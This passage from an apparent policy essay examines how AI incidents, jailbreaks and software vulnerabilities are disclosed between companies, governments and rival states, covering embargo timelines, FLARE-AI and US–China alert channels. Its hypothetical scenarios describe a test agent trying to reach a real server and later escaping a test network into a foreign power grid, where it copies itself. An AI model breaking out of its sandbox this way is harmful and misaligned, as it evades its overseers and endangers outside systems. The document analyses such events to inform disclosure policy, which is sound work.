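Keeping the reporter anonymous is much harder in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a detail that fits one in a hundred still leaves thousands of people who could have filed the report. If only six developers could have had a certain kind of incident, the same detail would usually identify the company. The intermediary could wait until three companies had reported similar failures and publish one lesson from all of them, but a dangerous failure might be repeated in the meantime. It could also remove details, but that would make the lesson less useful. A sensible rule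 would promise anonymity only for near misses, since incidents that harm outsiders tend to become public anyway because the victims know about them.

Confidential reports are also less likely to be corrected, because people can't object to what a report says about them if they can't read it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its public account on 30 July to make clear that the maintainers of the hacking test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it, and that an unknown third party had set up another system involved. An intermediary could get some of the benefit of publication by showing the relevant part of a report to anyone it names, and by letting a few outside experts check the report's conclusions under the same restrictions as the intermediary's staff.

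A lesson about a flaw that nobody has repaired yet could help attackers, and would have to wait for the repair.

Calder's near miss would be easy to publish in this form. The intermediary would receive the technical steps from the log. It could then tell everyone, without revealing that the agent was Calder's, that an agent had tried to reach a real company's server during a test of hacking skill and that only a firewall rule had stopped it. Other developers could check the same day whether their own tests had a second barrier.

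## Sharing vulnerabilities that can be used to attack

Other developers can learn from Calder's near miss without learning how to cause one. Vulnerabilities are harder to share, because the details a maker needs to fix a flaw also let an attacker exploit it until users install the fix. Suppose Calder's new model finds a flaw in the software of a widely used hospital infusion pump during testing. The pump's maker needs to know which lines of code are wrong, but that information would also help an attacker.

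Even a security patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. GLM 5.3, for example, turned Firefox's security fixes into exploits. Silvanovich (2026) wrote *Policy and Disclosure* for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. She thinks defenders should now assume that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as its patch comes out.

### Flaws in models and flaws in software

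A flaw in an AI model often affects several developers. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), researcher Ruth Appel explains that models trained on similar data or built in similar ways tend to share weaknesses. Developers can also rarely fix such flaws completely. Retraining might cut the success rate of Calder's jailbreak from 80% to 3%, until somebody rewords it and the rate rises to 40%.

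Delivering the repair is easier, at least for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because every customer gets the new version at once. Copies of an open-weight model may never get it. For ordinary software, delivery tends to be harder than the repair. A programmer can often correct the code in days, but thousands of hospitals then have to install the update. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, when a supplier has a fix ready but the companies that build its code into their products have not yet passed it on.

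AI has also made it possible to find many more software flaws. Silvanovich reports that her team now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes later. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out a typical procedure, with deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

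| Step | What happens | Use restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A human researcher confirms the flaw, and Anthropic tells the maintainers, with a suggested repair where it can | Originator control: Anthropic chooses who hears first |
| Embargo | The details stay private for up to 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 if it is not | Originator control with an end date |
| Fix | The maintainers write and release a patch | Purpose limitation, usually unwritten: they should use the report only for repair |
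| Publication | Anthropic generally waits 30 more days before giving full technical details | None |

If the maintainers don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic may give the maintainers 14 more days if they are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims to publish after seven days.

A researcher who finds a flaw can press its maker to fix it quickly by threatening to publish it, whereas an intelligence service punishes a partner by sending it less information. According to Project Zero (2019), makers had met its deadlines for 95.5% of the flaws it reported by July 2019. The threat doesn't prevent misuse, though, because a maker could quietly give the report to an intelligence service and still release its patch on time.

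The usual embargo was 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that this assumed other people were unlikely to find the same flaw, but when one model finds a flaw, another is now increasingly likely to find it too. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a flaw independently. Over a three-month embargo, the chance is about 6%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance is about 49% over a three-month embargo and 20% over a one-month embargo.

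A shorter embargo helps only if the maker repairs the flaw sooner. If the pump's maker needs 90 days whatever Calder does, publishing after 30 leaves hospitals exposed to every attacker for 60 days. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The two policies also differ on what should happen after a patch. The table shows when the details of a serious flaw would become public.

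| Policy | Fix ready on day 20 | Fix ready on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension |

If a flaw is fixed quickly, Anthropic gives users more time to install the fix before publishing the details. Silvanovich considers such a delay pointless, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch and users get a false sense of secrecy. She is probably right about skilled attackers. The delay may still hold up attackers who can't yet work out a flaw from its patch, but their number is shrinking.

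Both policies allow exceptions. Anthropic will agree to a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The pump's software would probably qualify. Project Zero has made five exceptions in twelve years.

### The flaws that Mythos found

By April 2026, Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic disclosed technical details only for some of the flaws that developers had already patched. It did not release the model to the public, but let selected organisations use it to check their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks.

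Anthropic also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It pays six outside firms to check what its models find, although some maintainers ask for the unchecked reports. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted the following:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
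| Reported without an independent check | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious ones, or 14%, and Anthropic explained that most were still early in the 90-day window. That explanation was weaker by November, though many of the later reports may have been recent. The two counts also cover different severities, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was adding work to an already overloaded system, and several maintainers had asked it to slow down.

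Anthropic has not always carried out its threat to publish, either. On 16 November it admitted that it had not published some serious flaws after the 90-day deadline passed, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The extension was good for users, but a maintainer who expects one has less reason to hurry.

The table also shows that Anthropic knew of up to 4,147 confirmed flaws that it had not reported, although other people had already reported some of them. A list of unrepaired flaws could be stolen, which is the same risk that Gekker and colleagues saw in a central store of findings.

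Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) that software makers had patched almost none of the flaws and that outsiders had to take Anthropic's figures on trust. Anthropic's disclosure ledger partly addresses the second objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

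At first, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. It adds the severity once Anthropic has told the maintainers, and the name of the project when the embargo ends. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so it proves less than the hash does. Until the embargo ends, the ledger also can't show that a finding is real.

Glasswing's partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026), even when a finding concerned software that other companies used. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying that partners had asked for this confidentiality. In May Anthropic let partners share findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed the norms of responsible disclosure. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions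 on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the change came as American lawmakers complained that secrecy could hinder defence.

The original terms show how originator control can keep information from people who need it. A bank that finds a flaw in a shared library wants to hide its own weakness, but every other user of the library needs the fix. The revised terms let the partner decide whom to tell and keep only the limits that protect users.

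The Pentagon confirmed in May that it was also using Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems. But a flaw that an agency finds in its own copy of a commercial product is also present in everyone else's copy.

### FLARE-AI

Flaws in AI models need a different kind of reporting, because the same flaw may affect models from a dozen companies. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, many developers offer outsiders no way to report a jailbreak, and most of the others ask for an overly broad promise of secrecy. Such a promise is a use restriction that the developer receiving the report imposes on the researcher who made it. It may keep the jailbreak from attackers, but it can also stop the researcher from warning other developers whose models have the same flaw.

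*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a standard report that every developer could use. It also proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and that a Disclosure Coordination Center send each report to everyone affected, according to Longpre and Appel's summary in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Some of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, a free online system for writing and sending such reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. SAFE would take reports from its members, but anyone can use FLARE-AI:

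1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the system refuses the report and directs the reporter to the authorities.
2. The reporter fills in six compulsory fields, which include the system affected, a description of the flaw and its effects. Optional fields cover such things as how to reproduce it.
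3. The system suggests developers, coordinators and public databases that should have the report.
4. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it to nobody.

The report is a machine-readable file that includes a disclosure plan. The paper's example report describes an attack that extracted part of an OpenAI model, and the reporter intends to publish it within 30 days through OpenAI and a public database of flaws. A reporter can also request an embargo. The design gives developers the full technical details but gives databases only what is public.

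The plan thus records when and through which channels information may spread, but not what recipients may use it for. Calder could write "only to test and repair your own models" in the description, but no software would act on it. A compulsory field for permitted uses would be easy to add and would at least make every recipient read the restriction.

Sending a report to many developers also makes the embargo harder to set. Suppose twelve developers have the same flaw in their systems, and each has a 90% chance of repairing it within 30 days, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve finish in time is about 28% (0.9¹²). If any don't, the reporter must either wait for the slowest developer or publish while that developer's customers are still exposed.

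A coordinator can handle such choices better than a form. FLARE-AI connects to the system that CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, uses for software flaws. CERT/CC's experts will review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations when it launched on 1 July.

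### China's 48-hour rule

This assumes that the recipient wants to repair the flaw and is free to keep it secret. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the duty as current law. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not share it with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, according to the security company Binary Defense.

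According to The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, China's disclosure rule emphasises preventing attacks on Chinese networks, but China also sees vulnerabilities as strategic resources.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team. They also found that partners of CNCERT/CC's own database have access to the reports. These partners include a contractor that works for the military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

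This is good evidence that intelligence officers can read the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them in attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more unknown flaws and called the rule a "likely" cause, based on less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso found that the Ministry of State Security also gets at least 1,955 flaws a year from 151 companies under a separate arrangement, so a rise in attacks would not show which source the hackers had used.

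The legal duty matters to an originator even if no official ever misuses a report. A Chinese company can't honestly promise to keep a flaw to itself, because its government has already decided who else will see it. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* notes that the duty would also cover American groups' Chinese subsidiaries. If the pump's maker has engineers in China, Calder should ask it to keep the report from them until the patch is out.

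### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft faced this problem in 2025. It gives security companies early notice of flaws so their products can block attacks on the day a patch appears. The recipients sign confidentiality agreements, and in 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking one.

In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state, which China denied. Microsoft had warned its partners about the flaws before it released its first patches on 8 July. The first attempted attacks came after that warning, on 7 July, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details.

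The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so others knew SharePoint had a serious weakness, and the hackers could have found it themselves. Microsoft has not publicly identified a leaker.

Bloomberg reported in August that Microsoft had restricted the warnings anyway. Companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer get sample attack code, only a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft based the restriction on recipients' legal obligations, so it didn't have to prove that any of them had cheated. Honest Chinese firms lost their early warning along with any dishonest ones, and their customers now have less protection on the day a patch is released.

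### American and European rules

Western governments also receive information about flaws they could use to attack. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. An agency that finds or buys an unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or police work against the danger to users, businesses and foreign relations. The government's stated preference is to tell the maker about the flaw.

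The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in this way in fiscal 2023. It did not publish how many it kept, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the preference is. Flaws that the government keeps can leak and be used in attacks. The National Security Agency had long used a flaw in Windows when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack code in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the code to disrupt British hospitals, many of which had not installed Microsoft's patch.

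The process also exempts flaws that an agency received under an agreement with a foreign government or private company. If Calder told its government about the pump flaw on condition that it tell nobody else, the agency might be unable to warn the pump's maker. A use restriction on a vulnerability should therefore always allow the recipient to tell whoever can fix it.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. Manufacturers must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

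More than fifty security experts objected to the draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government bodies would have a running list of unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence services could use. They asked lawmakers to forbid offensive use of the flaws and to let manufacturers wait to report them until 72 hours after a fix was available.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour reporting deadline but limited how widely reports are shared. The national team that first receives a report may delay passing it to the other teams on security grounds, and in exceptional cases ENISA gets only a general description at first. Lawmakers did not add the proposed ban on offensive use of reported vulnerabilities.

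| | Which flaws the rule covers | Who learns of them | May the state keep them for attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | All flaws that companies find in their products | Industry and police ministries, and partners of the national response team | No known safeguard prevents it |
| United States | Unknown flaws that agencies find or buy | A board of agencies | Yes, if the board agrees |
| European Union | Flaws that attackers already exploit | National response teams and ENISA | The Act doesn't expressly forbid it |

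The European duty resembles the Chinese one less than critics feared, because it applies only to flaws that attackers are already using. Calder's report to a European pump maker would trigger no duty as long as nobody was using the flaw to attack the pumps. An intelligence service also gains less from learning about a flaw that somebody else is already using, because defenders may soon notice and repair it.

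### What Calder tells whom

Calder can limit the damage a recipient could do by giving each only what it needs.

| Recipient | What Calder sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| The pump's maker | The faulty code, how to reproduce the failure and a suggested repair | At once |
| The government's cybersecurity agency | The severity and the expected date of the patch | At once |
| Hospitals | Which function to switch off | When the patch is ready, or as soon as attacks begin |
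| The public | Full technical details | 30 days after the patch |

The agency may want the product's name too. Project Zero publishes the maker and product soon after it reports a flaw. iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* reports Willis's 2025 argument that this would not help attackers because it leaves out the technical details. That argument is less convincing now that AI agents can find a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerns. For a pump with only a few thousand lines of code, the name alone might be enough for an agent to find the flaw.

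Deadlines protect Calder's hospitals from a slow maker, and the staged release limits what a leak would reveal, but neither stops the maker or the agency from using the information to attack. Calder should also get a written promise from each not to use the flaw for attack or let anyone else do so, though it will struggle to check that they comply. Attackers hide their identities, and someone who attacks the pumps during the embargo may have found the flaw independently. As AI makes independent discovery more common, a single attack becomes weaker evidence that a recipient broke its promise.

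A company that knows of as many flaws as Anthropic does could look for a pattern instead. Suppose it knows of 2,000 similar flaws, tells an agency about 1,000 chosen at random, and withholds the rest for a month. If attackers use 30 of the flaws it shared and 10 of those it withheld, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the company has good reason to suspect the agency or someone who stole the information from it. But an agency that used only three of the 1,000, each against one carefully chosen target, would almost certainly go unnoticed.

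## Sharing safety findings between rival states

Suppose in another test Calder's agent gets past the firewall and into the network of a power company in a hostile country. The company's engineers trace the intrusion to servers abroad, but they can't tell whether a developer has lost control of its software or a foreign intelligence service is preparing to cut off the electricity. Calder's government could tell them, but the two governments don't trust each other, and neither can punish the other for misusing what it learns. In the repeated game, the threat to stop sharing deters misuse, but these governments share so little that the threat would hardly matter to either.

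What they can still share depends on what the recipient could do with it.

| What one rival tells the other | Example | How the recipient could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| That an event has occurred | An agent escaped from a test at noon and is using these internet addresses | Publicity, or clues about what the sender can detect |
| How to make systems safer | A way to keep agents inside a test network | Making its own weapons more dependable, or looking for gaps in the sender's defences |
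| What its own systems can do | The score of Calder's model on a cyberattack test | Military planning, or catching up |

### Locks for a rival's weapons

The United States had to decide during the Cold War whether to share a safety method with its main enemy. Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had an interest in Soviet weapons having such locks too. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

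In his 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries but not with others.

| Country | Period | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | The idea of the coded lock, and basic designs | The details of American warheads |
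| China | 1990s | Some contact between weapons laboratories | The locks, which Chinese scientists had asked about |
| Russia | From the 1990s | Equipment and joint work to secure warheads and nuclear material | Warhead designs |
| Pakistan | After 2001 | Training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites | The locks |

Ding argues that whether rival states can share a safety technology depends on how complex it is. An early lock was little more than a coded switch, and a Soviet engineer who understood the idea could design one without seeing an American bomb. Engineers built later locks deep into the warhead, so teaching another country to make one meant revealing how the weapon worked. It also meant passing on practical knowledge that specialists acquire mostly by working together, which takes years of contact and a good deal of trust.

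American and Russian nuclear laboratories built trust in the 1990s. Contact between American and Chinese laboratories ended late in the decade, when American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs. The United States and Pakistan were suspicious of each other, and Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s was poor and cooperative, which may explain as much as the scientists' friendships do. But good relations can't easily explain the Soviet case, since the sharing took place around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. It is also unclear how much the American designs influenced the locks that Soviet engineers later built.

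Some AI safety methods resemble the early lock. The advice to put a second barrier between the test network and the internet fits in one sentence, and a rival's engineers could follow it without learning anything about Calder's model. A method of training a model not to deceive its developers is more like the later locks. Explaining it properly could reveal how Calder trains its models, and the same training might make the rival's models more useful.

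### A ranking of areas for cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of this problem for AI safety research: joint work could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets (such as the weak points of a power grid), or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They then rated four areas of work.

| Area | More dangerous AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
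|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are best suited to sharing because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and the parties can agree beforehand what the check may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still see how its security works, and a rival that helped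 to write the checking software could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people to find flaws in it.

Evaluations are riskier to share because testers use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use them to improve its own. Tests of biological or hacking skill also contain expert knowledge that a government may want to protect. Rivals could start with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Shared computers are the hardest to restrict to safety research because they can train other models just as well.

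The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and deliberately left the benefits of each area for later work. This is a serious gap, because if protocols are safe because nobody learns anything new, they may also achieve little. A shared definition of an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues include under protocols, is an exception. Two governments that agree on what counts as an incident and which facts to pass on reveal almost nothing by doing so, and can then warn each other much faster.

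### What inspectors may do with what they see

Rivals already reveal sensitive facts about their chemical and nuclear industries, though usually to an international inspectorate. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention's Confidentiality Annex and the OPCW's policy for applying it set these rules:

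1. The state that supplies information decides whether it is confidential and chooses one of three levels of protection. The OPCW's Director-General can also protect information that the state left unmarked.
2. The OPCW asks only for what it needs, and only staff who need the information may see it. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.
3. During an inspection, a state may protect sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, provided it can still show that it is complying with the convention.
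4. Other member states routinely receive some of the declarations, so that they can judge compliance for themselves. They may use them only in connection with their rights and duties under the convention.
5. The OPCW generally needs the state's express consent before it releases confidential information to anyone else.

This arrangement combines purpose limitation with a weaker form of originator control, because the inspected state can't veto the routine circulation of its declarations. A state with that veto could hide a violation by classifying it.

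Under its standard inspection agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may not give other governments what its inspectors learn, apart from specific information that its governing board needs. A state can also ask inspectors to examine its most sensitive design documents on its own premises. As with an enclave, the inspectors can then answer their questions without copies going to the agency in Vienna.

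If somebody at the OPCW breaks confidentiality, the Director-General must investigate and can discipline the person. In a serious case, the Director-General can waive the person's legal immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission handles disputes involving a member state. But the OPCW isn't liable for what its staff leak, and a government that misuses a declaration mostly risks embarrassment.

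States therefore take their own precautions. American law forbids inspectors to send chemical samples from the United States to a foreign laboratory. In 2010 Iran barred two IAEA inspectors, accusing them of false reporting and of disclosing information too early, but the agency rejected the accusations. When the inspected state polices confidentiality, it can use an alleged leak as a reason to remove inspectors it dislikes.

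The worst known misuse of the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq was by a government that supported them. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years. The Security Council replaced the mission with one whose staff worked directly for the United Nations instead of being on loan from governments.

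AI has no inspectorate like the one created by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took more than a decade to negotiate. In much less time, two governments could copy the convention's rule for classifying information and its practice of reading documents on the owner's premises.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China spent much of 2026 discussing AI risks. Fudan University (2026) says President Trump's visit to Beijing in May made discussion of the subject more pragmatic. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed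 an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping accepted the idea when they met in Washington later that week. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI to begin by November. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

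In November Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods too, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would fall somewhere between the ranking's lowest-risk area and one of its riskier ones, depending on whether the two sides share general procedures or the techniques themselves. There is no public sign that either government has offered evidence of what its own country's best models can do.

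Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That builds on a November 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

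It is unclear whether the alert channel is working yet. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Accusations of copying and spying

The talks took place amid accusations of theft. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous"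 Chinese models. He also said the two presidents had not discussed spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

Despite all this, the leaders reached the agreement on alerts less than three weeks after the distillation accusation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that some experts still saw room to cooperate on crisis management and shared weaknesses in cybersecurity. Both governments seem able to treat warnings separately from their disputes.

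The accusations do more damage to the exchange of testing methods. American companies have most of the best methods, and a company that believes a Chinese competitor is copying its model won't want to help that competitor measure how good the copy is.

If a Chinese developer reported an escaped agent and attached the logs, American officials might find signs in them that the developer had trained the agent on an American model's answers. The officials could then use the safety report as evidence for sanctions, so the developer has good reason to want a notice that contains no logs.

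### The case for narrow notices

Rival states have agreed before to warn each other about dangerous accidents. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident with a nuclear weapon that could create a risk of war. States adopted a similar rule for civil nuclear power only after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. A convention that September required states to report such accidents if the radiation could affect another country. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident and its likely course. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence.

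A notice about Calder's agent could prevent the power company's government from retaliating for an attack that nobody ordered. Suppose that government initially sees a 30% chance that the intrusion is an accident. It believes that a foreign government would send a notice within an hour in 80% of accidents, and that an attacker would send a false one 10% of the time. If a notice arrives within the hour, the government's estimate that the intrusion is an accident rises to about 77% (0.24 ÷ 0.31). If it believes attackers would send a false notice half the time, its estimate rises only to about 41%.

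A useful notice therefore contains information an attacker would not want to reveal. If Calder's government lists the addresses the agent is using and explains how to block it, the engineers can check the list within minutes and stop the intrusion. An attacker who sent the same list would ruin its own operation, unless it kept another way in.

The notice also reveals little that the recipient couldn't learn from its own records, since the agent is already inside the recipient's network.

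### The case that a rival will exploit any exchange

A sceptic would reply that a rival could learn from even a short notice that Calder's model can escape from a test network, and how long Calder took to detect the escape. Ten notices would show which kinds of failure recur. The rival could publish the notices to embarrass American companies. It could also let the agent keep running on an isolated machine to study the agent's methods.

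The rival may not send any notices itself. Calder's government would see a Chinese incident that reached its own networks, but it might never learn of one that stayed inside China. Having a channel also doesn't guarantee that the rival will answer. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Sceptics can point to inspections in Iraq as proof that a great power will spy through a safety arrangement if it gets the chance. China's vulnerability rule is another reason for caution, because a Chinese software maker must tell its government about any flaw that Calder reports.

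These are strong arguments against giving a rival logs, test techniques or details of unrepaired flaws. They are weaker against a notice about an incident that has already reached the rival's networks, because withholding it would hide little and might lead to retaliation. Calder's government benefits from giving that warning even if the rival never gives one back. The sceptic is probably right about a near miss that stayed inside Calder's network, and the government should keep it to itself or publish the general lesson.

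Nobody outside the two governments has seen the American–Chinese channel handle an incident, so the case for notices still relies on nuclear precedents. An AI agent is harder to describe than a reactor accident because it can copy itself to new addresses after the notice goes out, and Calder may need days to learn everything it has done. Calder's government would have to send a first notice within the hour and correct it as it learned more.

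The first notice would include the time of the escape, the known addresses, instructions for blocking the agent and the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions. It would leave out the model's test scores and Calder's logs. It would also leave out the flaw the agent used to get in, which would be reported to the software's maker instead. The government can't enforce any restriction on the notice, so the notice should include only what the government could accept being published.
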